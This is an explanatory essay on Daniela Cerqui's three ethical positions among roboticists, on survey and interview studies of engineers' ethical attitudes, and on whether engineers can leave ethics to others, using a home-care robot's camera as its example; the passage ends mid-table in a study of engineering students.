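# Three ethical positions among roboticists: indifference, present social values and global justice

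## What are the three positions, and where do they come from?

Roboethics is the branch of applied ethics that deals with the conduct of the people who design, make and use robots. The Italian roboticist Gianmarco Veruggio coined the word in 2002, and in January 2004 he brought roboticists together with philosophers, jurists and social scientists in Sanremo for the first international symposium on the subject. The anthropologist Daniela Cerqui identified three ethical positions in the two days of debate. Some people regard their work in robotics as strictly technical and accept no social or moral responsibility for it (the indifferent position). Some want robots to respect the values and conventions their society now accepts (the conformity position). Others judge robotics by its effects on inequality between countries, generations and groups, and ask whether rich countries should develop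 it differently (the global-justice position).

The classification is only a few sentences long. Later writers repeated it in shortened forms that left out, among other things, a criticism of the conformity position and most of the point of the global-justice position.

### The symposium at Sanremo

In *The Birth of Roboethics*, an extended abstract for a workshop in Barcelona, Veruggio (2005) wanted the debate about the ethics of robotics to start before an accident or a scandal forced it. Robots were about to enter homes and hospitals, and he saw a warning in recent history. Nuclear physicists and genetic engineers had faced the ethics of their fields' applications only after troubling events, when a shocked public in many countries wanted the work halted or strictly controlled.

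The Scuola di Robotica, the Genoa association that Veruggio headed, organised the symposium with a robotics laboratory in Pisa and a theological institute in Rome. It took place on 30 and 31 January in Villa Nobel, where Alfred Nobel spent his last years and wrote his will. The organisers' closing report, Scuola di Robotica's *Primo Simposio Internazionale di Roboetica* (2004), lists Hirochika Inoue, a pioneer of Japanese humanoid robots, and Ronald Arkin of the Georgia Institute of Technology among the speakers. The second day included talks on robots in medicine and in the care of disabled and old people. Scuola di Robotica's *Anteprima di Ciao Robot* (2007), a notice for a documentary about the event, puts the attendance at about a hundred experts.

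Cerqui's classification does not appear in the closing report. Veruggio reported it in the Barcelona abstract, more than a year after the event. By then Cerqui was studying attitudes to robots. *Do we want to share our lives and bodies with robots?* (Arras and Cerqui, 2005) presented a survey of 2,000 people, and its title page lists her affiliations as the cybernetics department at Reading and the institute of anthropology and sociology at Lausanne.

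### Three questions about ethics and robots

The ethics of robots can mean how roboticists should act, what rules a robot should follow, or whether a robot can be a moral agent. Veruggio uses the word "roboethics" for how roboticists and users should act. In a joint interview with his colleague Fiorella Operto, who helped to organise the symposium, he insisted that roboethics is the human ethics of designers, manufacturers and users, not an "ethical chip" in the hardware or "ethical behavior" in the software (Veruggio and Operto 2010, in *Ethical and societal guidelines for Robotics*).

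Machine ethics is the attempt to build moral rules or moral judgement into a machine. Researchers can work on it without settling whether the machine is a moral agent, meaning something whose actions are themselves right or wrong and which might bear responsibility for them. Opinions on moral agency already differed widely when Veruggio (2006) set out four views of what a robot is in *EURON Roboethics Roadmap*. Many people consider robots mere machines. The theologian José Maria Galvan holds that they have an ethical dimension because humans make them to extend human powers. The philosopher Luciano Floridi counts artificial agents as moral agents even if they lack free will and mental states, since they can act for good or evil. J. Storrs Hall, of the Foresight Institute in the United States, expects machines that surpass people morally as well as intellectually.

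Asaro (2006), in *What Should We Want From a Robot Ethic?*, divided the field differently, into the ethical systems built into robots, the ethics of the people who design and use them, and the ethics of how people treat robots. He argued that a good approach should address all three together.

Cerqui's classification is about how roboticists should act, and none of her positions requires a view on moral agency. An engineer who thinks of robots as mere machines could hold any of them. But the conformity position also involves machine ethics, because a designer who wants a robot to follow social conventions has to give it rules or some other way to recognize those conventions.

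A value is something that a person or group considers good and uses to judge actions, such as privacy or independence. A social norm is a shared expectation about what people should or should not do in a given situation, such as knocking before entering a bedroom. Norms often protect values, as knocking protects privacy, but the same value can support different norms in different places. A value is accepted if a group approves of it, but it is justified only if there is good reason to approve of it. Veruggio says robots should keep to "conventions". In the roadmap, he gives that word two senses: a formal agreement such as a treaty, and "a practice established by general consent". The second sense is the one that fits a robot in somebody's house.

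### The positions applied to a home-care robot

A home robot might remind an old woman who lives alone to take her medicines, steady her when she gets up, fetch things from the kitchen and send pictures to her daughter. In his roadmap, Veruggio describes such robot assistants to the elderly as always available and reliable. The problems he lists for home robots include threats to privacy, behaviour that nobody can predict because the machine has learned it, and doubt about who is liable for harm. He also recommends monitoring the mental health of lonely people who live with such technology.

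People who hold the **indifferent position**, in the 2005 wording, "consider that their actions are strictly technical", and they do not believe that their job brings any moral or social responsibility. Their priority is that the machine works. Such an engineer checks that the arm can bear the woman's weight, that the robot understands her voice and that the battery lasts the night, but leaves it to the company, the customer or the law to decide whether the camera should run in her bedroom.

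Veruggio's description combines a lack of interest in ethics with a belief about who is responsible, but a person can have one without the other. One programmer may never have thought about the camera, while another may have thought about it at length and concluded that legislators should settle the matter. Veruggio is also not neutral, since in the 2010 interview he urged roboticists not to accept a merely technical role and leave moral reflection to others.

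**The conformity position.** Its holders put their questions in terms of "good" and "bad" and refer to cultural values for the answers. They feel, Veruggio wrote, that robots "have to adhere to social conventions", which includes "respecting" and helping humans, for instance in implementing laws or in helping elderly people. The quotation marks around "respecting" are his, probably because he doubts that a machine can respect anybody in the full sense. (In 2010 he proposed writing a star after such words when they describe robots, so that a person has intelligence and a robot has "intelligence*".)

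This group's first concern is that the robot behave as a decent carer in that society would. It should knock before entering, address the woman in the polite form if her language has one, not repeat to visitors what the doctor told her, and not send pictures that the law on personal data forbids. These issues arise as soon as the robot is in the house, which is presumably why Cerqui, or Veruggio on her behalf, called them "short-term".

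Roboticists who hold the **global-justice position** are concerned first with who gets robots and benefits from them, and who goes without. Veruggio's example is the digital divide, meaning unequal access to digital technology, "between South and North, or young and elderly". People in this group are aware of the gap between industrialised and poor countries, and wonder whether industrialised countries should change how they develop robotics to make it more useful to the South.

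Someone who holds this position would ask about the home-care robot's price and the research behind it. The money spent on a machine for a well-wired city flat might instead have paid for a simple lifting aid that a rural clinic with two nurses could afford and repair. The divide between young and old also matters, because a robot that needs a smartphone for setup may be useless to the older people who need it. In the same abstract, Veruggio warned that excessive patenting could make robots too expensive for many people to benefit.

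The conformity and global-justice positions are compatible, since a designer can want a robot to be both well-mannered and cheap. They differ in what they take for granted. Someone who asks only whether the robot treats the woman properly assumes that such a robot should exist and that she should be the one to have it.

### How the wording changed

Cerqui's classification has reached readers mostly through other people's accounts. Besides the Barcelona abstract, there is an undated Italian version, Veruggio's *La nascita della Roboetica*, which he probably wrote between April 2005 and early 2006, because he looks back on the Barcelona workshop and forward to one planned for 2006. That later workshop, held in Genoa with funding from the European Robotics Research Network (EURON), produced the roadmap of July 2006. Veruggio and Operto (2006), a journal article, followed in December in *Roboethics*.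 Operto gave a briefer version when Hankins (2008) interviewed her for the Bassetti Foundation, and another, IRI's *Roboethics*, is on the website of the IRI, a robotics institute in Barcelona.

| Version | Robots must keep to conventions | Values are relative | Gap between rich and poor countries | "What for?" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Veruggio, Barcelona abstract, 2005 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
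| Veruggio, Italian version | yes | yes | yes | yes, as two questions |
| Veruggio, roadmap, July 2006 | no | no | yes | no |
| Veruggio and Operto, article, December 2006 | no | no | yes | no |
| Operto in Hankins, 2008 | no | no | only as a "digital divide" | no |
| IRI, website | no | no | no | no |

The conformity position changed subtly after 2005. In 2005, the position was that robots have to adhere to conventions. From 2006 on, it covers people who "refer to" cultural values and social conventions when they express an ethical concern. The later wording describes how these people argue but leaves open what they want robots to do.

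The missing remarks matter more. In a bracketed comment after the Barcelona abstract's description of the conformity position, Veruggio writes that such considerations are important, but that the values that define "bad" and "good" are relative: "They are the contemporary values of the industrialized countries." So a designer who gives the home-care robot "society's values" has chosen the values of one society at one time, quite possibly a rich one. The roadmap unintentionally illustrates this when Veruggio reports that Japanese society sees humanoid robots as a way for people to stay active in old age "without being a burden to other people". The idea that an old person who needs help is a burden is itself a value judgement, and not every family would share it.

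Elsewhere in the roadmap he still writes that definitions of good and bad differ between ages, cultures and societies, though he also devotes a chapter to principles he calls universally adopted. But this caution no longer appears next to the position it was aimed at, so the 2006 texts present the three positions as a neutral list.

The other lost remark concerns the global-justice position. Its holders "do not formulate explicitly the question what for", according to the Barcelona abstract, but the question is implicit in what they ask. In Italian, Veruggio turned it into two questions, *a chi gioverà* (whom will it benefit?) and *perché farlo?* (why do it?). The answers can differ, since a home-care robot might benefit old people in rich and poor countries alike, and one could still ask why a society would rather send them a machine than a visitor. *Ethics and Robotics*, a text on the website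 of the philosopher Rafael Capurro, asks openly about benefit: "For whom and by whom are robots developed?"

It is unclear whether these remarks are Cerqui's or Veruggio's. The brackets around the comment on values and the switch to "we" in both remarks suggest that Veruggio added them when he reported her classification. But the Italian version has no brackets, and an anthropologist like Cerqui might be expected to point out that values are relative. Cerqui co-edited *Ethics in Robotics* (Weber, Weber and Cerqui, 2006), the journal issue that carried the shortened version, so she presumably saw the classification without the remarks and accepted it. She could have done so because the remarks were never hers, or because she thought a summary didn't need them.

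The phrase "long-term" has misled people most. The IRI website describes the global-justice position as a concern with ethical questions that may arise in the long term, and leaves out inequality. That definition includes a roboticist who worries about conscious machines in 2080 but excludes one who worries about what a care robot costs today. The 2005 text is closer to the reverse. The gap between North and South already existed in 2004, and if there is a reason to call it long-term, it is that such gaps take decades to build up and to close.

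The phrase does not refer to human extinction either. Veruggio reported such fears earlier in the abstract, but he did not connect them to Cerqui's positions. He cited the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who warned of robots that replicate themselves, and the computer scientist Bill Joy, who thought that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology might make humans an endangered species. In the roadmap, Veruggio looked only about ten years ahead and set aside robot consciousness and free will as premature, but he kept the "long-term" position in his list.

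The group said to hold these positions also changed between versions. In the Barcelona abstract, the positions emerge from a debate among roboticists, philosophers, jurists, sociologists and others. In the Italian version they belong to "scientists and researchers", in both texts of 2006 they come from "the robotics community", and the IRI observes them in "the research community". An anthropologist's interpretation of two days of discussion among about a hundred people had become a claim about a whole profession, although no version gives the number of people who hold each position.

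## Do roboticists really divide into these three groups?

Roboticists probably don't divide into these three groups. They do express views like these, but one person can hold several at once, and some common views fit none of the three. A few small studies suggest that roboticists are less indifferent to ethics than they appear from their published papers. It is much harder to judge how many hold the global-justice position, because the research below barely covers inequality between rich and poor countries.

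### One person, several positions

Veruggio does not say whether Cerqui grouped the people in the room or their arguments. If she grouped arguments, her groups do not show how many kinds of roboticist there are, since one person can make arguments from more than one group.

The positions also concern different questions: whether roboticists are responsible for robots' effects on society, how a robot should behave, and whom robotics should serve. An answer to one doesn't settle the other two, so even if each had only two possible answers, a person could hold any of the eight combinations without contradiction.

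A single engineer could belong to all three groups. She might design the arm of the home-care robot and think that the robot should never film in the bedroom, and that the state should buy one for any pensioner who can't afford it. She might also think that neither matter is her business at work, since regulators decide about cameras and parliaments decide about subsidies.

Suppose a roboticist refuses to work on weapons but has no particular view about robots in homes or in poor countries. He isn't indifferent, because he accepts responsibility for what he builds. But his objection isn't about social conventions or unequal access either, since he would still refuse if a robot weapon complied with all its country's laws and every army in the world could afford it. The three groups leave out opposition to particular uses. They also leave out people who would rather nobody built home-care robots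 at all, and people who think their society treats old people badly and want the robots to follow better conventions than the accepted ones.

The classification can still be useful for summarizing the main lines of argument at a conference, even if they overlap, but it is a poor guide to how the profession divides. In her interview for the Fondazione Bassetti, Operto said only that "we mainly find three positions" in the robotics community, which leaves room for others.

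To find out whether roboticists form groups, researchers would have to ask the same people all three questions and check whether their answers are correlated. For instance, people who deny any responsibility might also care little about inequality.

### What roboticists answer when someone asks about ethics

*Integrative Robo-Ethics* (Fleres, Veling and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to such a test. A philosopher on the team spent three months in a British robotics laboratory in 2017 and more than three months in a French research department in 2018, and made one-day visits to two Italian laboratories in 2019. At each place he gave a seminar on Mady Delvaux's 2016 draft report to the European Parliament, which proposed a code of conduct for robotics engineers and a legal status of "electronic person" for the most sophisticated robots. He then handed out a paper questionnaire. Fifty-seven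 people filled it in, from master's students to full professors.

One question was whether programmers are responsible for the behaviour of the robots they program. Sixty-two per cent answered that several parties share the responsibility, and 15 per cent that the programmer bears more of it than anyone else. So at most 23 per cent can have thought that programmers bear none, which gives a rough upper limit on the share of this sample who held the indifferent position. The limit is rough because a programmer might accept liability for a robot that breaks someone's wrist and still feel no responsibility for how robots affect society.

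A third of the respondents had run into an ethical dilemma in their work, and 63 per cent had not. Fleres and colleagues consider a third a high rate, on the ground that moral dilemmas ought to be exceptional. The "no" answers are harder to interpret, since a person who never notices dilemmas would give the same answer as a person who never meets any. Opinion was also split on whether social robots, which are built to interact with people in a human-like way, can pose real risks to humans: 47 per cent thought so and 39 per cent did not. (Elsewhere in the article the team writes that the majority answered no, which doesn't fit these figures.)

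The written answers are more useful for testing Cerqui's classification. The team sorted what people wrote about the role of ethics into four positions:

- Robots pose no real risk, and ethics is not relevant to robotics research.
- Robotics needs ethics so that users will accept robots.
- Ethics is essential to the field.
- People should behave ethically in general, and robotics is no exception.

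As with Cerqui's positions, there are no counts.

The view that ethics is irrelevant resembles the indifferent position but mostly rests on different reasons. Several respondents argued that a social robot is no more dangerous than a car, a knife or a smartphone. This is a claim about how much harm robots do, and someone who believes it might still take full responsibility for that harm. One respondent, "Erik", came closer to Cerqui's description. He expected the law to regulate robots once companies develop them, and thought robots that stay in the laboratory can never be a real risk.

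Cerqui's classification has no category for the view that ethics helps robots gain acceptance. An engineer who holds this view would make the home-care robot knock before it enters the bedroom because customers dislike machines that enter unannounced. The robot would behave as a supporter of the conformity position wants, so nobody could infer the engineer's position from the product. The people who called ethics essential, or simply the right thing to do, clearly accept some responsibility, but most of them did not say whether robots should follow society's present values or some other standard.

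Even these four positions do not divide people neatly. The team gave each participant a pseudonym, and "Mary" appears under three positions. She wrote that careful design reduces the risks, that ethics is the key to peaceful life with robots, and that it should be a top priority. "Christian" appears under two. The pseudonyms may not be perfectly reliable, since almost the same sentence appears under both "Rita" and "Matt". Still, the team seems to have sorted answers rather than people, as Cerqui may have done in Sanremo.

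The questionnaire had no question about inequality or poorer countries, so it could not measure the global-justice position. A few respondents raised related concerns anyway. "Greg" objected that the proposed code of conduct was unclear about whose "best interest" it meant: "for who? For what? Spreading capitalism and democracy?" Veruggio added nearly the same two questions to the Italian version of Cerqui's classification. "Eleonore" feared that businesses would automate to cut costs at the expense of the population, and wanted politicians to prevent it. "Vincent" gave military drones as an example of an unethical use that politicians could regulate, a kind of objection that Cerqui's classification leaves out.

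Vincent also wanted independent ethics committees to guide research, and thought laws should come afterwards. Others distrusted politicians more broadly. "Alan" wrote that political views should not influence scientific development, and "Yvonne" wrote that policymakers take their ideas from science fiction. Such remarks do not necessarily show indifference. A roboticist may reject political control because she thinks her profession should regulate itself, in which case she accepts more responsibility than a colleague who waits for a law.

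A sample of fifty-seven people in four places cannot represent European robotics, and a quarter of them did not consider themselves robotics researchers. They had also just heard a philosopher explain the draft report and criticise parts of it, so their answers show what people think shortly after a discussion of ethics. Fleres and colleagues also sometimes conclude too much. They took the fact that 56 per cent had never heard of the draft report as a sign that most practitioners attend only to the technical side of robotics, but many people who care about privacy do not follow the committees of the European Parliament.

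Battistuzzi, Grassi and Sgorbissa (2024), in *Exploring the ethical sensitivity of Ph.D. students in robotics*, studied a narrower subject, the ability to recognise an ethical issue and give it importance. They invited 29 first-year doctoral students at the University of Genoa, and 21 took part. The students read an online story about an engineer who takes experimental drones to an earthquake site, and at certain points they wrote down whether they saw an ethical concern and what it was. The story branched according to their choices, so not everyone reached every scene.

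| Scene | Students who saw an ethical concern |
| --- | --- |
| A company that funds the drones presses for their use in real rescues, although they still have faults | 20 of 21 |
| The engineer admits to the rescue commander that the team has little experience of landing on water | 9 of 13 |
| The team has forgotten its spare generators and may have to borrow one from the firefighters | 2 of 5 |
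| The drones may film casualties, and the engineer wants to arrange a press release | 19 of 21 |

Many students saw a concern in the scenes that everyone read, but their explanations were uneven. In the scene about the company, all 20 students who saw a concern mentioned safety, but only four mentioned pressure from the funder. In the scene about filming, ten of the 19 repeated the text's statement that the team must protect civilians' privacy.

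The results also show how hard it is to label a person from one answer. Battistuzzi and colleagues counted student 37 among those who saw no ethical concern in the engineer's talk with the commander. Yet the student wrote that the engineer "should be honest with the Incident Commander", who would then decide. Honesty is an ethical duty, even if the student didn't call it one. In the other three scenes, the student objected to the company's financial interests, to the team's unreliability and to any sharing of the images outside the rescue effort. So a person can leave one decision to somebody else, as an engineer with the indifferent position would, and still take responsibility for much of the rest.

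An engineer might also accept full responsibility for the home-care robot and still not notice that the insurer who pays for the research would like to see the daughter's pictures. The study can detect such oversights, but it can't measure how many students think their work is purely technical. It also didn't include a scene about which countries can afford rescue drones.

The set-up may also have contributed to the high totals. An introduction explained what an ethical issue is, and the question used the word "ethical". The researchers acknowledge that this may have led students to look for one. Eight students declined to take part, and nobody investigated why. If they declined because ethics bored them, the most indifferent students are missing from the results.

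### What they talk about when nobody asks

Cheon and Su (2016), in *Integrating Roboticist Values into a Value Sensitive Design Framework for Humanoid Robots*, used existing interviews from an oral-history project of the IEEE, an engineers' association, which had recorded the lives of more than 90 pioneers of robotics. They chose the 27 pioneers who had worked on at least one humanoid robot, because they thought that robots that resemble people and move among them raise more ethical questions than others. They each coded the interviews separately before agreeing on common themes.

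They found very little about values or ethics. Some of the pioneers mentioned reliability, transparency and human dignity, but safety came up by far the most, and by safety the pioneers usually meant that the robot should not physically injure its user. Seventeen of the 27 had come to robotics by chance or drifted into it from another field. Many were interested in humanoids as a way to study how people move, speak and think.

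Cheon and Su connect the emphasis on safety with the pioneers' engineering backgrounds. They also admit that an oral history may leave out personal motives and philosophies. I think this second point matters more for Cerqui's classification, because the interviewers asked about childhood, careers, research problems and the future of robots, and a roboticist who cares about ethics may answer such questions without mentioning it.

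Some remarks in the interviews do hint at a position. One pioneer said he enjoyed working with people from other fields, who now included lawyers and philosophers, so he was hardly indifferent. Another observed that lawyers, juries and judges determine who is liable when a machine injures someone, and that robots are not much different. He may have meant that engineers can leave the matter to the courts, or he may have been describing the law. The frequent talk of safety is also ambiguous, because all engineers want a home-care robot not to drop an old woman, including those who think their job ends there.

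Published papers contain even less. *The Sustainability Gap in Robotics* (2026) used a language model, DeepSeek-V3, to analyse nearly 50,000 robotics papers on the open-access repository arXiv from 2015 to early 2026. About 6 per cent mentioned social impact, under 2 per cent mentioned ecological impact, and under 2 per cent mentioned sustainability. About 7 per cent mentioned at least one of the three. These shares barely changed in a decade, although the number of papers rose from 80 in the first quarter of 2015 to more than 3,100 in the first quarter of 2026.

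In their discussion, the researchers say that "well under 2%" of publications mention environmental, social and sustainability-related impacts. That contradicts their result for social impact, and 7 per cent is the better figure for mentions of any kind.

The model also compared each paper with the United Nations' 17 Sustainable Development Goals, a list of aims for 2030 that includes ending poverty and reducing inequality. This comparison is the only large body of evidence here that bears on the global-justice position. The model matched papers leniently, finding a relevant goal for all but 0.3 per cent of them and matching 88 per cent with the goal on industry and innovation. Yet it matched only one paper with the goal on poverty and under 2 per cent with the goal on reduced inequalities. Most of the papers in that small group did not give the goal as a motive.

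The count of impacts depends heavily on wording. The researchers instructed the model to check for the terms "sustainability", "ecological impact" and "social impact" or their derivatives. A paper on care robots could discuss loneliness and dignity for a page without using any of these terms, and a paper with a single empty phrase about social impact would be counted. The instructions did not cover privacy, consent or social norms, so *The Sustainability Gap in Robotics* offers no evidence about the conformity position. The researchers did compare four language models, which applied different thresholds but produced similar overall patterns.

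### Why interviews and papers point different ways

In Genoa, 20 of 21 doctoral students found a problem in a scene when the question contained the word "ethical". The humanoid pioneers hardly mentioned ethics when talking about their careers, and 93 per cent of papers do not mention broader impacts. The students, pioneers and writers of papers are different people, so the comparison is loose, but much of the difference probably comes from whether they were asked about ethics.

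A paper about a robot gripper has to convince reviewers that the gripper works better than earlier ones. A paragraph about who could afford it takes up space and may invite objections, and leaving it out usually doesn't hurt the paper's chances. The writers may still have discussed the question at length with colleagues or raised it with an ethics committee. *The Sustainability Gap in Robotics* proposes compulsory impact statements and sustainability as a criterion in peer review, which fits this explanation. If conferences adopted these reforms, the share of papers that mention social impact would presumably jump within a year, but that would not show that roboticists had changed their minds.

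Interviews and questionnaires have the opposite weakness, because it is easy to tell a visiting philosopher that ethics is important, and people like to make a good impression. Battistuzzi and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their study, though they point out that at least one student denied any ethical concern in each of the four scenes.

Neither method shows what engineers do when an ethical choice takes extra time or money, but fieldwork might. For *Toward a pragmatic and social engineering ethics*, Sorenson (2019) spent five months among engineers in a Danish industrial robotics project, combining observation and interviews to compare their everyday work with formal engineering ethics. An observer could notice an engineer who praises ethics in meetings but leaves the bedroom camera running, or one who never uses the word "ethics" but sets the camera to stay off unless the old woman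 turns it on.

General statements about the profession need the same caution. The abstract of Zawieska's *Disengagement with ethics in robotics as a tacit form of dehumanisation* (2020) describes limited or missing engagement with ethics in "some parts of the robotics community". Fleres and colleagues attribute to her the stronger claim that most engineers do not consider ethical concerns relevant enough to robotics research. Their own respondents don't fit that description well, since most seemed willing to accept a compulsory code of conduct.

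### Roboticists and the people their robots affect

A roboticist can sincerely want robots to respect people's values and still be wrong about what those people value. Studies that question only roboticists cannot detect this. REELER, a research project with European Commission funding, interviewed both robot makers and "affected stakeholders". Its researchers conducted 160 interviews across both groups and studied 11 types of robot in 13 European countries, according to REELER's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, which covers the project up to the end of 2019. They treated ethics as a matter for anthropology more than for philosophy, as REELER's *Responsible Ethical Learning in Robotics* explains, and studied the responsibility between robot makers and the people who live with the results.

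The project found a clear gap between those who fund and develop robots and those who are supposed to use them. The designers of the home-care robot, for example, might assume that the old woman wants cheerful reminders from seven in the morning, when she would rather be left alone until ten. They would hold the conformity position in good faith but build a robot that fails to meet that position's standard.

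REELER also considers people who may never see or touch a robot but are still affected by it, such as a care worker who loses hours because her clients now have robots. Concern for such people is close to the global-justice position, and the project built a computer model of how robots might affect employment, wages and income inequality. But the fieldwork took place in Europe, so it provides little evidence of what roboticists think they owe to poorer countries.

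It mainly recommends that robotics projects employ "alignment experts", who would help bring the views of affected people into development. Some roboticists could support this because they want to understand the old woman better, while others would be glad to leave the whole subject to a specialist and return to working on the arm.

The studies therefore differ in which of Cerqui's positions they could have detected at all:

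| Study | Indifferent position | Conformity position | Global-justice position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fleres and colleagues | partly, through questions on responsibility and the use of ethics | hardly, since the questions were about engineers' conduct more than robots' manners | no question, only stray remarks |
| Battistuzzi and colleagues | only failure to notice a problem | partly, through privacy | no |
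| Cheon and Su | no, since silence fits any position | only if the speaker raised it | only if the speaker raised it |
| *The Sustainability Gap in Robotics* | no, for the same reason | no | only if a paper states the motive |
| REELER | not counted in its summary results | indirectly, through the gap between makers and users | indirectly, and only within Europe |

A short survey about a single robot could give better evidence of whether roboticists divide into these groups. It might ask each roboticist three questions: who should decide whether its camera runs in the bedroom, what the robot should do when a daughter wants pictures that her mother doesn't want to send, and whether the roboticist's employer should develop a lifting aid for rural clinics instead. If the answers to one question helped predict the answers to the others, there would be some reason to speak of groups.

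## Can an engineer reasonably treat ethics as someone else's job?

An engineer can reasonably treat ethics as someone else's job only for some decisions. If she builds a home-care robot, she can fairly let parliament decide whether the state should pay for such robots, and let an old woman decide whether she wants one. But the engineer can't hand over the ethics of choices she makes herself, or of risks that only she and her colleagues know about. None of the usual arguments for the indifferent position shows that an engineer's work is strictly technical, though each contains something true.

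The robot's camera is a good test. The robot needs it to find its way around the flat and to notice if the woman has fallen, but it doesn't need to keep the pictures. Somebody on the team has to decide whether the robot will, by default, store video and send it to the company's servers or delete each image after use, a choice that a programmer may see as one line in a configuration file.

### Is a robot neutral until somebody uses it?

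According to the neutrality argument, technology is neither good nor bad in itself, and moral responsibility begins with the person who uses it. The same video from a home robot might show a daughter that her mother is lying on the kitchen floor or show a thief where the mother keeps her purse, and the engineer will never meet either of them. On this view, leaving decisions to users also respects them. An engineer who removes the robot's recording function because she finds it creepy has made a decision that arguably belonged to the family.

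But the robot needs a default setting. Many people never open a settings menu, so a robot that records by default will record in many homes where nobody chose it. If it doesn't record by default, some families will lack a video that would have shown the doctor how a fall happened. There are decent reasons for either default, but each puts either the woman's privacy or her daughter's peace of mind first.

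Cerqui, who identified the three positions, later made a related argument with Kevin Warwick of the University of Reading. Cerqui and Warwick (2009), in *Technoethics*, treat every device as the result of a design process that passes on social values. People usually discuss the ethics of technology in terms of its impact, but the two think nobody can assess that impact properly without first understanding those values. They use privacy as their example. A team that makes the home-care robot record by default may have assumed, without discussing it, that a good daughter checks on her mother every day, or that safety matters more than privacy at eighty-five.

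To accept this, one need only agree that a design makes some uses easier than others and that the designer could have chosen differently. One need not believe that a camera contains values as a physical part. The people who make a robot differ greatly in how much they influence its use. The manufacturer of its screws has almost no influence over what happens in the bedroom, while the person who sets the default has a lot.

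Decisions that look purely technical can have such effects too. Vekhter and Biswas (2023), in *Responsible Robotics*, describe a delivery robot that locates itself with a particle filter, an algorithm that keeps many guesses about the robot's position and favours those that fit the sensor readings. More guesses make the robot more reliable but need more computing power. With too few guesses, the robot may mistake a neighbour's driveway for the customer's and leave a sensitive package at the wrong house. In another example, engineers have to replace an expensive laser sensor with ordinary colour cameras. A laser sensor measures distances, so its data usually reveal less about a person than video does. If the home-care team makes the same substitution, it will put colour cameras in a bedroom to save money.

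An engineer who sincerely believes that users should decide also has to make the setting easy to find and explain in plain words where the pictures go. The robot should ask the woman herself what she wants, since the daughter will probably set it up.

### Should managers, regulators and voters decide?

The case for leaving ethics to others is partly democratic. Nobody elected the engineer, and her knowledge of motors and control software gives her no special insight into how families should look after their old people. If she builds her moral views into ten thousand robots, she imposes them on households that may disagree. Companies have managers who answer for the product, and countries have legislatures and courts, so an engineer who follows the specification and obeys the law might just be showing proper modesty.

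Some of the Danish engineers whom Sorenson studied held versions of this view. One man, who oversaw all robot development at his institute, thought of ethics as an item to tick off as "not relevant" to industrial robots. He considered a machine ethical if it met the safety regulations and carried the CE marking, a manufacturer's declaration that a product meets European requirements. When Sorenson told the engineers stories about the ethical consequences of introducing such machines, they began to see ethical issues in their own projects. But they felt either that these issues were not their responsibility or that the design plan, the hierarchy or the customer left them no room to act.

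The democratic argument works well against an engineer who wants to overrule everyone else, but it doesn't excuse one who keeps quiet. Managers and legislators can only decide about things they know. A legislator is unlikely to know that this robot, when it gets stuck behind the sofa, sends live video to a remote operator who steers it free. If the engineer explains this to her manager and suggests a different default, she isn't imposing anything on anyone, because the manager still decides.

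Many engineers have promised to do this much. The IEEE's code of ethics, which Sorenson quotes, commits its members to "hold paramount" the public's safety, health and welfare, and to report dangers promptly. The sociologist Erin Cech argues in *Trained to Disengage?* (2010) that professions have a special responsibility to the public because they hold a virtual monopoly on whole areas of social life. The monopoly is weaker in robotics than in medicine, where practitioners need a licence. But neither the old woman nor her daughter can inspect the robot's software, so they depend on the people who wrote it.

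Sorenson has little faith in the codes. She objects that holding something paramount is a feeling or an attitude, which doesn't tell an engineer what to do at work. She also cites research in which engineers told to follow a code of ethics made decisions the same way as before. So the codes are good evidence that the profession has accepted some responsibility, but not that its members act on it.

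The manager may listen carefully and still leave the recording on. If that is legal and the harm is modest, the engineer has probably done her part and can keep working there with a clear conscience. If it is illegal or seriously dangerous, she has to do more, which might mean refusing the task or going to a regulator.

### Is research too far from its uses?

A university researcher may accept all this for people who build products but deny that it applies to her. Suppose she develops software that recognises a human body in poor light. It could help a care robot detect a fall at night or help a weapon find a target. She can't predict who will use her work, and if she had to answer for every possible use, she could hardly publish anything.

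This is right about uses that nobody could have foreseen. But a use can be easy to foresee even when the work is far from the market. If she trains the software on videos of old people in bedrooms, and a manufacturer of care robots pays for the project, she knows quite well what it will be used for. A fairer rule holds people responsible for the uses they foresaw and for those they would have foreseen with an ordinary amount of thought.

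That includes misuse. An engineer can easily foresee that a daughter might use the stored video to find out who visits her mother, or that the company will want it for training its next model. It is harder to foresee that the mother's heirs might one day search the footage for signs that she was no longer fit to change her will.

A researcher who foresees a bad use may not have to stop. She might train on videos of actors, or design the software to work with a sensor that can't identify anybody. For some research, though, the indifferent position is close to correct. A mathematician who proves a theorem about the stability of control systems can't do much about the bedroom camera, even if the robot's arm depends on her theorem.

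### Does one engineer make any difference?

An engineer may also agree that the recordings are wrong but see no point in objecting. If she refuses to write the code, a colleague will write it in an afternoon. She may lose her job, and the robot will still film the old woman.

The wider difficulty is called the problem of many hands. When many people contribute to a harm, there may be nobody who knew and controlled enough to be responsible for all of it. For example, the home-care robot might come to store ninety days of bedroom video through several separate decisions. The vision team keeps the images to improve fall detection. The server team chooses ninety days because its other products use that period. The app team adds a live view because daughters in a trial asked for one, and a lawyer covers everything in the terms and conditions. Each step is fairly sensible, but the company ends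 up with ninety days of video of an old woman getting undressed without anyone having decided to keep it.

Each person's responsibility need not shrink as more people take part. If two people steal a piano together, each is fully guilty of theft.

An objection can also be worth raising when it has only a small chance of success. Suppose the company will sell 10,000 robots, and an engineer who questions the default at a meeting has one chance in twenty of changing it. On average, her question protects 10,000 × 1/20 = 500 households, in exchange for ten awkward minutes. If she would lose her job for asking, the calculation changes, and somebody with a family to support may reasonably stay silent about a minor harm. But many ethical questions at work are closer to the first case. Sorenson complains that engineering ethics focuses too much on dramatic conflicts, such as the one in 1986 before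 the space shuttle Challenger was launched despite engineers' objections and was lost.

She concludes that ethics should be less about the individual engineer's character and more about how teams make decisions, and she wants ethnographers to take part in design. The story of the ninety days supports her first point. A company could, for example, require one named person to approve everything the robot stores. But that person would rely on the vision team to mention that it was keeping the images, so the other engineers would still have to think about the issue.

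### How engineers learn to leave ethics out

Engineers may find these arguments convincing partly because of their education. For her 2010 paper, Cech followed 245 students who had entered engineering programmes in 2003 at four American institutions: MIT, the University of Massachusetts at Amherst, Smith College and Olin College. The students filled in a web survey each year for four years. In the first and third years, they rated how important several things were to a successful career, from 1 (very unimportant) to 5 (very important).

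| Importance to a successful career | First year | Third year | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Professional and ethical responsibilities | 4.31 | 4.19 | −0.12 |
| Understanding the consequences of technology | 4.39 | 3.94 | −0.45 |
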